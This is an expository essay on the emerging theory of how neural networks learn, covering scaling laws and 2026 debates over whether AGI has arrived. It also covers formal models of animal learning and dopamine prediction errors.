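The people who build today's AI systems know the laws their networks follow because they wrote them, whereas Thomas Newcomen didn't know the laws that governed the heat in his engine. Simon and colleagues start from this point in their April 2026 argument that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. Researchers in many sciences have to infer the governing equations from observations, but deep learning "directly exposes" its equations of motion, and anyone who trains a network can record every weight at every step. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than an unknown law.

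Some researchers call the emerging theory of how neural networks learn "learning mechanics", because it describes how a network's weights change during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move through space. The theory mostly explains how learning works, though developers already use a few parts of it to build networks.

### What the update rule leaves open

The law is the gradient-descent step from LeCun's mountain in the fog, applied to all the weights at once:

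θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) is the list of weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes (one for each weight), and η is the step size. Companies usually train language models with more elaborate rules, such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Those rules are just as explicit.

You can't tell in advance from the equation what a network will learn, partly because L measures the network's error on particular training data. The same equation produces a chess player if the data are chess games and a translator if they are French and English sentences.

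Another difficulty is that each slope depends on all the other weights, so in general you can only find out where the steps lead by taking them. Training DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, which would take almost 19,000 years on a machine that did a trillion operations a second. The result is a list of 70 billion numbers, and you would still have to test the network on chess to find out whether it could play.

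Theorists have solved the equation exactly for some very simple networks. Take one with just two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. Suppose it should learn to multiply by s, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². If the two weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, the product p = ab changes at the rate

2p(s − p)

p grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If p starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to s after about 1.0 units of time when s is 4, and after about 3.5 when s is 1. Under suitable conditions, larger networks of this kind, called deep linear networks, learn each pattern in the data this way, so they learn the strongest pattern first and the weaker ones later. According to Simon and colleagues, ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. But a linear network can only compute weighted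 sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, so its solution shows how learning can unfold over time but not why deep networks can do so much.

### Networks that memorised nonsense

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that embarrassed learning theorists. They took 50,000 small photographs, each labelled with one of ten categories such as "frog" or "truck", and replaced every label with one chosen at random. Then they trained a standard network on the relabelled photographs.

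The network learned all 50,000 random labels, but it was right on about 10 percent of new photographs, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same kind of network also got every training photograph right, and it was right on 86 to 89 percent of new ones.

To see the problem, consider how classical learning theory explains success on new data. A learner that can express very few rules is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, so if it does fit them, it has probably found a real pattern. In a simple version of the theory, a learner chooses one of H possible rules after seeing n examples. Its error rate on new examples then exceeds its error rate in training by at most about

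√(ln H / 2n)

if we ignore a small term for bad luck. With 1,000 rules and 50,000 examples, this is roughly one percentage point. But the network had about 1.6 million weights. If each takes up 32 bits, H is about 2 to the power of 53 million, and the limit comes to 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the guarantee is worthless.

With random labels, the network made no mistakes in training and was wrong about 90 percent of the time on new photographs. A guarantee based only on the type of network and the number of examples must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points, even when the labels are true and the real gap is much smaller. Theorists already knew that counting weights gave silly numbers, and this result showed that the subtler measure they had hoped for, of what a network can express, couldn't give sensible ones either. A useful guarantee has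 to take account of something else, such as the data or how gradient descent arrives at one of the many sets of weights that fit.

By 2017, neural networks were already recognising faces and translating web pages. Their builders evidently hadn't needed a theory of why the networks worked on new examples, since the best-known theory couldn't explain it.

The current explanation, as Simon and colleagues describe it, is that training seems to favor simple functions and real-world data have patterns that suit this bias. For example, a few words in any language account for most of its use, and photographs of very different things share many statistical properties. This is the kind of match between learner and world that the no-free-lunch theorem requires. But nobody has a general, precise definition of the simplicity that training favors. One candidate is program length, the measure used in Solomonoff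 induction. If that is right, the mathematics behind AIXI would help explain systems that people built without it.

### The edge of stability

Some of the newer theory makes exact predictions. Suppose the loss for one weight is a simple bowl, L = ½hw², where h is the curvature. A high h means a narrow valley with steep sides. The slope at w is hw, so one step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

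Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The weight approaches the bottom of the bowl, at zero, only if this number is between −1 and 1. For a positive h, that means

h < 2/η

With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. If the curvature is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other but ends up a little lower each time. If the curvature is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1. After 50 steps, the weight is about 117 times as far from the bottom as when it started.

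A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. The cautious advice would be to choose a step size, η, that keeps the sharpness well below 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained typical networks using all of the training data at every step. They found that the sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, whichever step size they had chosen. In a simple bowl, training would diverge once the sharpness passed 2/η. The networks' loss jumped about, but it kept falling over longer periods.

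Researchers call this the edge of stability, and a second weight helps to explain it. Let the loss be ½uw², where the second weight, u, is also the curvature in the direction of w. The slope with respect to u is ½w², so each step lowers u by ½ηw². While w is small, u barely changes. If u is above 2/η, w swings more and more widely, which lowers u quickly. Once u is below 2/η, the swings die away. The instability thus corrects itself by moving the network to where the curvature is lower.

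In this toy model the curvature can only fall, but in real networks something keeps pushing it back up. Nobody has explained this quantitatively for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues report that a fuller version of the theory closely predicts the path of a realistic network's weights when each step uses all the data. Most training uses a small random batch at each step, for which the theory is less complete.

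Even a complete version of the theory would describe how a network's weights change. It would apply equally well to a network learning to recognise frogs and to one memorising random labels.

### A formula for the loss

The result that has mattered most to companies is one that nobody derived from first principles. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, its data and the computation used to train it increase. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this scaling law:

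L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The first term is a floor that no network can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

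1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This is equivalent to giving each correct next token a probability of about 14 percent.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training it took nearly as much computation as training Chinchilla, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. DeepMind therefore expected Chinchilla to be better, and it did beat Gopher on most tests. The 2020 work had recommended that companies use most of any extra computation to train larger networks. Because its fit was flawed, several companies spent a lot of money on networks that were too big for their data.

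The 2022 formula needed correcting too. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered much of DeepMind's data from a published graph and fitted it again:

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

For Chinchilla this gives about 1.97, which is hardly different, but the recommended size of network changes much more. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With that product fixed at Chinchilla's value, the original constants put the lowest loss at about 32 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens, while the corrected ones put it at about 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens. The corrected result is close to the model DeepMind built and to what its other two methods of analysis had suggested.

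Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, thinks people read too much into such formulas. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him saying that scaling laws aren't a property of the universe but "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the trend in the number of transistors on a chip. Simon and colleagues also call them empirical laws, but point out that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm started that way. Both comparisons are fair, since Kepler's laws also held for planets discovered after his death, because gravity acts on those too, while Moore's Law slowed as engineers ran into physical limits. Until somebody explains why the loss follows these curves, nobody can be sure whether scaling laws will keep holding as Kepler's did or weaken as Moore's did.

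Within its range, a scaling law is a small theory of design. Engineers can use it to work out what to build to reach a target loss with a given amount of computation. To support premise 1, it would have to let them work out what to build to reach a target level of intelligence.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

In one case, theory came before the practical method. Before training a network, someone has to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size. The best values often depend on the network's size. Trying 20 step sizes on a network that costs $10 million to train would cost $200 million.

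The difficulty is that many small changes add up. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each about 1, and a training step moves each of its weights by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total. The total then rises by 0.001 × n, which is 0.1 for a unit with 100 inputs but 10 for one with 10,000. A change of 10 could wreck the network. For weights like these, the step size should be inversely proportional to the network's width.

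Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for every part of a network by studying what happens as its width goes to infinity. Earlier theorists had solved one infinite-width limit, but in that limit the weights barely move and the network never learns new features of its data. With Yang's rules, the network keeps learning features at any width. The best step size also stays nearly the same as the network grows, so you can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

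The 2022 paper "Tensor Programs V" used theory to work out how training settings, such as the learning rate, could be tuned on a small model and reused on a much larger one. In one test, settings tuned on a model with 40 million weights were used to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, and it outperformed the published model of the same size. All the tuning took about 7 percent as much computation as training the large model once.

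This method helps builders, though Simon and colleagues say the theory doesn't fully account for how well it works. The proofs are about networks of unlimited width, but the method works on networks nowhere near that wide.

### What nobody can predict yet

The exponents in the scaling laws, such as 0.34 and 0.28, still come from fitting curves. Theorists have linked them to the structure of the data, the design of the network and the training rule. Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework can reliably predict them before training in realistic settings. They list this among ten open problems they expect a theory to solve within a decade, along with why Adam and similar rules train language models better than plain gradient descent does.

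Particular abilities are even harder to predict. The scaling law can predict that a bigger model's loss will be 1.90, but not whether that model will be able to do your accounts. Part of the reason is that a small improvement can matter a lot in a long task. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about 0.5 percent of these jobs, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 60 percent. To forecast a model's success rate, you would have to know how its loss relates to its accuracy on each step, and how the steps depend on one another.

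Experts who make such forecasts from experience can be badly wrong. In 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of progress towards AGI, released ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation expected before the launch that even an AI that solved the games would need more moves than people do. Within months, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on almost every level.

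### Replies to the sceptics

Simon and colleagues answer five objections from people who doubt that anyone will ever have a theory of deep learning, or that one would be worth the trouble.

They answer the complaint that researchers have tried for decades without success by pointing out that large working networks are fairly new, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. The first point is a good one, because researchers discovered the edge of stability by measuring networks, not by proving theorems. The size of the field is weaker evidence, because thousands of people can look for a theory that doesn't exist.

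Other sceptics object that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than language models. The paper concedes that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but says that understanding one small part can still be useful. Yang's tuning rules support this, which makes it the most convincing of the five replies.

The third objection is that people care about what a model does, and a theory of weights is too low-level to explain it. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers can study a network as physics, biology or psychology. Their own subject, learning mechanics, is the physics. The biology is the study of mechanisms inside trained networks, and the psychology covers a model's abilities, personality and goals. They say that the physics is further from the psychology than the biology is. That is reasonable, but it means that learning mechanics could succeed completely without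 being what the original argument means by "the equations of general intelligence".

Some researchers would rather have a theory of data. The paper argues that we need both and includes evidence that the data may matter more. In one experiment, image generators with quite different designs produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. Researchers have also found that the internal representations of language models and vision models become more alike as the models improve, although this apparent convergence depends heavily on how they measure it. If a network's contents mostly reflect its data, then a full account of a language model would have to cover much of what people write about. Sutton called the contents of minds irredeemably complex, so he would expect that account to be very long.

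The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human scientists are more likely to make the breakthroughs with AI's help, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. Their forecast looks less safe than it did in April. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. If a machine did find the theory, it would be another example of LeCun's point that an invention can come before its explanation. The need for oversight is a better reason than the forecast for people to keep working on the theory.

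### Whether an AGI already exists

Premise 3 of the original argument is that nobody has built a working AGI. Several prominent people now deny it. In early 2026, a comment in the journal Nature declared that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved" (quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later decide AGI arrived about now, perhaps with this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived.

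AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Huang had defined AGI earlier in the year, when he also said it had been achieved. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The strongest evidence for Astra is its result on ARC-AGI-3. Ordinary people can solve all the games. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (programs that connect a model to a game), and it scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

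Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories. OpenAI had found in July that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Many news reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, which says it made the same mistake, explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol got its 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7 percent, still about eight times Sol's score.

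The higher score is fair, because people who play a game also remember what they were thinking a minute ago without having to write it down. On 96 percent of levels, Astra took fewer actions on the Provider Adapter harness than the median person who completed the level, which suggests that it learned the games quickly and didn't just try everything. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra couldn't solve all of them.

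ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says it is "not claiming" that Astra has reached AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, an ARC Prize co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive and that it doesn't prove Astra is an AGI. He expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and says the key question is how robust the new ability is. He also claims some credit, because Astra's notes on the games recorded objects and rules in a compact code of its own, and he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He may be right about what such a system needs. But OpenAI hasn't explained how the ability arose, and if it came out of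 training without anyone designing it, Astra supports Sutton more than Marcus. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his later comment that Astra still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also answered the Nature comment, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that its claim confuses good performance on tests with general intelligence, and succeeds only by changing what AGI has always meant. They are right that a good score on a fixed list of tests shows less than it seems to. Their other complaint, that statistical approximation is not intelligence, is harder to defend with Legg and Hutter's definition, which they cite. That definition ignores what happens inside an agent, so an approximation that did well enough in enough environments would count as intelligent.

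Newer models haven't settled the matter. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, autumn 2026), Ethan Mollick asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could match most human experts in most kinds of mental work done at a computer. When he tried it, the model worked out from a single instruction how to control an undocumented keyboard and wrote six games for it. He still called it only "almost" AGI, because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition also leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs.

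Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored two points more than Astra on a widely used index of general ability. It also led a test of factual recall that penalises made-up answers, scoring 54 on a scale from −100 to 100 (Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026)). Google has also released 544 elementary questions, such as naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign, to check whether models get easy things right every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the leading models have improved a lot on these questions over six months, but Google is inviting the public to send in more everyday questions that models still get wrong.

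In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. He says benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, but they aren't all forecasting the same thing. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in October that AGI would arrive in 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction. He contrasts it with a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By his account, the panel's definition requires an AGI to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more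 than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050, but it answered in April and May, months before Astra, so some members might now give an earlier date.

Premise 3 still seems true, though less clearly than a year ago, if AGI is defined, as it is here, as having a range of abilities about as wide as a person's. Astra can learn a new game faster than most people, and few people could have written Fable's keyboard software. But most adults can be trusted to answer simple questions, and can learn a job over several months while its goals keep changing. Nobody has yet published good evidence that any AI system can do both. Someone who cares more about what a system does best than about its gaps could reasonably disagree.

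### What follows either way

If these systems do count as AGI, premise 3 is false, so the argument from machines fails, and so does the claim that builders need a theory of intelligence first. Simon and colleagues write that people still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in the daily work.

The builders of today's AI systems used plenty of theory, but none of it was a theory of intelligence. They used calculus to find the slopes, probability theory to define the loss, scaling laws to choose the size and sometimes Yang's rules to set the step size. Newcomen likewise had the benefit of what others had learned about air pressure. The AI builders' tools can also be used to train a network to forecast rain or to memorise random labels. The tools helped people run the training, and people found out what it had produced by testing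 it.

Even if premise 3 is false, the argument from people could still support the conclusion.

If these systems don't count, premise 3 stands, and the argument from machines depends on premise 1. People will then disagree about what is missing. Deutsch, who thinks language models are the wrong approach, can say that the unknown theory would fill the gaps. Someone who expects further work on current methods to be enough can point to ARC-AGI-3, where the best score on the Standard harness went from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent within a few months without anyone announcing a new theory of intelligence. That isn't conclusive, because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works and may have kept an idea to itself.

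## What formal theories of learning have explained about humans and animals

The argument from people depends on premise 2, that anyone who knew the equations of general intelligence would also understand human thinking well. Nobody can test this without the equations. But psychologists have had equations for smaller parts of learning for more than fifty years, and the best of them show how much a formula can explain about a mind.

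### Learning from surprise

If a light always comes on before food arrives, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. In 1968 Leon Kamin reported that this kind of pairing isn't enough for learning, contrary to what many psychologists had thought. He trained animals with one cue until they had learned what it predicted, then presented a second cue together with the first, followed by the same outcome as before. The animals learned almost nothing about the second cue, however often they met it. Kamin called this blocking and suspected that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them.

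Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe what happened next. In May 1969, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner presented an equation for Kamin's idea at a conference he attended. In a simplified form, it is

change in V(A) = α × (λ − V(total))

V(A) is how strongly the animal expects the outcome because of cue A, and V(total) is the sum of these expectations over every cue present. λ is the strongest expectation the outcome can support, which we can set at 1, and α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected.

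If α is 0.3, cue A has a strength of 0.3 after one trial. On the next trial the error is 0.7, so A gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. After ten trials its strength is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. When cue B is then added, the animal already expects nearly all of the food, so the error is only about 0.03 and B gains less than 0.01 on its first trial. Because A and B split the remaining error equally, B never gets past about 0.014. If the animal had met both cues together from the start, each would have ended at 0.5.

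Rescorla and Wagner already knew about blocking, so it wasn't a prediction. Their equation also implies an odder effect, called overexpectation. An animal is trained with cue A alone and cue B alone until each has a strength of 1, and then the cues are presented together with the usual portion of food. The animal expects 2 and gets 1, so the error is −1 and both cues lose strength, even though the food keeps coming. Rescorla reported this effect in 1970.

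The equation also predicts some human judgments, including mistaken ones. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment in which Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower asked volunteers to diagnose imaginary patients. One disease was common and the other rare, but patients with a certain symptom were equally likely to have either. The volunteers diagnosed these patients with the rare disease more often. The equation reproduces this mistake because cues compete to predict an outcome. Other symptoms were better signs of the common disease, which weakened the link between this symptom and that disease. The rare disease had no better sign, so its link to the symptom was stronger.

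Siegel and Allan point out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, which adjusts the weights of a simple neural network. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the delta rule in 1960, and engineers used it in filters that remove echoes from telephone lines. Both rules perform gradient descent on the loss ½(λ − V(total))², so psychologists and engineers separately arrived at a simple version of the method that now trains language models.

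But a machine that only adds up its cues can't learn some things that animals can. For example, animals can learn that a light means food and a sound means food, but both together mean no food. In the equation, if the light and the sound each have a strength of 1, together they add up to 2, when the right answer is 0. No choice of strengths gives the right answer in all three cases.

The equation also ignores time within a trial, so it can't explain why a delay between the light and the food matters. Pearce and Hall (1980) note that blocking could instead happen because the cue, rather than the food, loses its effectiveness. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* objects that models of this family predict a hypothetical strength but don't specify how it turns into behaviour. They can therefore predict which of two rats will respond more, but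 not by how much. Blocking is also less reliable than textbooks suggest. In 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues published 15 experiments that failed to produce it.

Researchers have proposed many replacements, but a review quoted by Siegel and Allan found that each was highly complex, had at least as many failures of its own, or both. So the equation survives as a rough theory of the mechanism, one that captures the effect of surprise but leaves out much else.

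### Prediction errors in the brain

In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto extended the idea to time. In their method, temporal-difference learning, a learner doesn't have to wait for the food to find out that its expectation was wrong. It can compare its expectation now with its expectation a moment later. The error at time t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

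r(t) is the reward at that moment, V(t) is the reward the learner expects from then on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a light comes on, there is a short pause, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so it expects nothing beforehand. The errors are then

| Trial | When the light comes on | During the pause | When the juice arrives |
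|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

As the monkey learns that the light predicts the juice, the prediction error moves from the juice back to the light. If the juice fails to arrive after the monkey has learned this, the error is −1 at the moment the juice was due.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that certain brain cells signal this error. The cells release dopamine, a chemical long associated with reward. Schultz had recorded from them while monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. Early in training, most of the cells fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the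 cells' firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

The match with these recordings is more impressive because Sutton and Barto were inspired by animal behavior and didn't know what dopamine cells did when they designed the algorithm. Not everyone was convinced at first. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, journals rejected an earlier paper on the theory seven times before it appeared in 1996.

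Later experiments tested the idea more directly. In 2001, Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz put monkeys through Kamin's blocking procedure and found that dopamine cells hardly responded to the blocked cue. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to make rats' dopamine cells fire when an expected reward arrived, as if the reward were a surprise. This caused the rats to learn about a cue that would otherwise have been blocked, which is good evidence that dopamine drives learning rather than merely accompanying it.

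In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro also used the method in a program that taught itself backgammon and came close to the best human players. The deep networks that later learned arcade games from scratch used temporal-difference errors too. Within its narrow subject, then, this equation does what the original argument expects of the equations of intelligence, since engineers have built working programs with it and biologists have used it to explain part of the brain.

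The theory doesn't specify what the learner should notice, though. To get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain has a separate signal for each moment since the light came on, and they said virtually nothing was known about how it does this. They also pointed out that a single number for "better than expected" leaves out what kind of reward it was, so an animal might learn to approach food when thirsty.

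Sometimes the machine came before the discovery about the brain. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind found that a program played arcade games better if it learned the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. Will Dabney and colleagues then asked whether dopamine cells do something similar. Imagine a cell that learns faster from good surprises than from bad ones. If the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, its expectation settles at

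10 × (rate for good surprises) / (rate for good surprises + rate for bad surprises)

A cell that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises comes to predict a reward of 5. One that learns four times as fast from good surprises predicts 8, and one that learns four times as fast from bad surprises predicts 2. If a reward of 6 arrives, the cells that predict 2 and 5 fire more than usual, while the one that predicts 8 fires less. If the reward were always 5, every cell would come to predict 5, so the spread of their predictions carries information about the spread of rewards.

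Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that mouse dopamine cells differ in this way. Each cell switched from firing less to firing more at its own reward size, and cells with a higher switching point were more sensitive to good surprises. From the cells' responses, the researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received. They used other scientists' existing recordings, but the theory gave them a reason to look for a pattern they might otherwise have mistaken for noise.

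### A challenge from looking backwards

Researchers in a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, think the standard account is wrong. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn by starting from the food and looking back for what came before it, rather than by starting from the light and predicting food.

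*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the central quantity in this theory, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), as a difference between two averages:

association = (memory of the cue when rewards arrive) − (memory of the cue in general)

Suppose a tone sounds once a minute, sugar follows three seconds later, and a mouse remembers the tone for just those three seconds. The mouse remembers the tone at every reward but only 5 percent of the time overall, so the association is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If sugar were equally likely at any moment, the mouse would remember the tone at 5 percent of rewards on average, and the association would be zero.

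In simulations, ANCCR reproduces blocking, overexpectation and other classic results, so those results can't show which theory is right. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests where the theories predict different results. In one, they gave sugar to mice that had never been in an experiment, at random times averaging 12 seconds apart. The dopamine response to the sugar grew in every mouse. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should have been largest at first, when the mice had no reason to expect sugar, and then shrunk a little. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to learn that they liked sugar.

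In another test, mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone, and the researchers then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking. The standard theory predicts a weaker dopamine response to the tone after this change, because a more distant reward should count for less, but the response hardly changed. When the researchers stopped giving sugar, the mice stopped licking long before their dopamine response to the tone disappeared.

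The standard theory predicts that the burst of dopamine will slide backwards from the reward to the cue, as the errors do in the table above. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported seeing this in mice, but Jeong and colleagues looked for it and didn't find it.

The main reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues at Harvard (2025). In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, they trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then gave them extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less for the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed.

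This result is hard to explain with a theory that looks backwards from rewards to cues. If the extra rewards double the total, the mouse in the example above has the tone in mind at only about half of all rewards, so the association falls from 0.95 to about 0.45, whether or not another cue signals the extra rewards. Temporal-difference learning can explain the result. Unsignaled rewards make the waiting time between cues more valuable, so the original cue is a smaller improvement over waiting. If another cue signals the extra rewards, that cue gains the value instead of the waiting time.

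*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR, arguing that the Harvard group's conclusion is premature because the mice may have treated the two cues as partly the same. If so, every reward still followed something like the original cue. This could be right, but it adds an assumption to the theory after the result was known. An experiment with cues that mice seldom confuse, such as a smell and a touch, would be a fairer test.

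The strongest recent evidence that animals learn by looking backwards comes from how fast they learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a tone with sugar about once a minute for one group of mice and about once every ten minutes for another. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn, and the second needed about 9. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half to learn, and nine out of every ten pairings in the faster schedule made no difference.

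ANCCR predicts this. To turn "the tone usually comes before sugar" into "sugar usually follows the tone", a mouse can use Bayes' theorem:

P(sugar follows tone) = P(tone came before sugar) × (rate of sugar) / (rate of tones)

The two parts of the right-hand side have to cover the same stretch of the past. The mouse can update the first part only when it gets sugar, so if sugar comes a tenth as often, the mouse has to learn ten times as much from each drop.

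The rule also predicts that leaving out some rewards should increase what mice learn from each one that remains. Burke and colleagues gave mice the tone once a minute but sugar after only half of the tones. These mice learned after about 45 rewards, about half as many as mice that got sugar after every tone. But the rule failed at longer gaps. Mice that got one pairing an hour should have learned after 1.3 pairings but took 3.6.

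Temporal-difference learning has a learning rate, but the theory doesn't specify its value. Burke and colleagues adjusted the rate by hand to match the time between rewards, and the result fitted the behaviour approximately. They reasonably call this adjustment ad hoc. Their result therefore counts against the standard theory as a full account of learning, but it doesn't rule out that dopamine signals a prediction error.

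The question remained open in 2026. The Harvard and San Francisco groups have each produced much of the evidence for their own side, but one study in rats included members of a third laboratory. That study, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* by Garr, Cheng and colleagues, also found that extra rewards weakened the dopamine response to the cue for that particular reward. Other researchers think dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, or sets the learning rate directly. An equation can therefore fit decades of experiments and work well in machines but still be wrong about what the brain calculates.

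### How far a lesson spreads

None of these equations explains what a rat that has learned about one tone will do when it hears a slightly higher one. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for this. His paper appeared 300 years after Newton's *Principia*, and he began by asking whether psychology could hope for a law as general as the law of gravitation. His answer was

g(d) = e^(−d/k)

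Here g is the chance that the animal treats a new thing like the familiar one, d is the psychological distance between the two, and k sets how quickly g falls as d grows. If one unit of distance cuts g to 60 percent of its starting value, two units cut it to 36 percent and three to about 22 percent.

Shepard derived this by asking what an ideal learner should do. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Some range of colours around that berry's colour is presumably poisonous, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where the berry lies within it. If the range has width s and the berry is equally likely to be anywhere in it, a berry at distance d also falls within the range with probability

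1 − d/s

as long as d is less than s. Otherwise the probability is zero. The bird then averages over the widths it thinks possible.

If widths of 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the three probabilities at a distance of 1 are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which average about 0.71. The average is about 0.42 at a distance of 2, 0.29 at 3 and 0.17 at 4. Each step removes between 29 and 43 percent of what was left, so the curve is already close to an exponential, in which each step removes the same share. The curve is exactly exponential for one smooth distribution of widths, and it starts steep and flattens out whatever the distribution.

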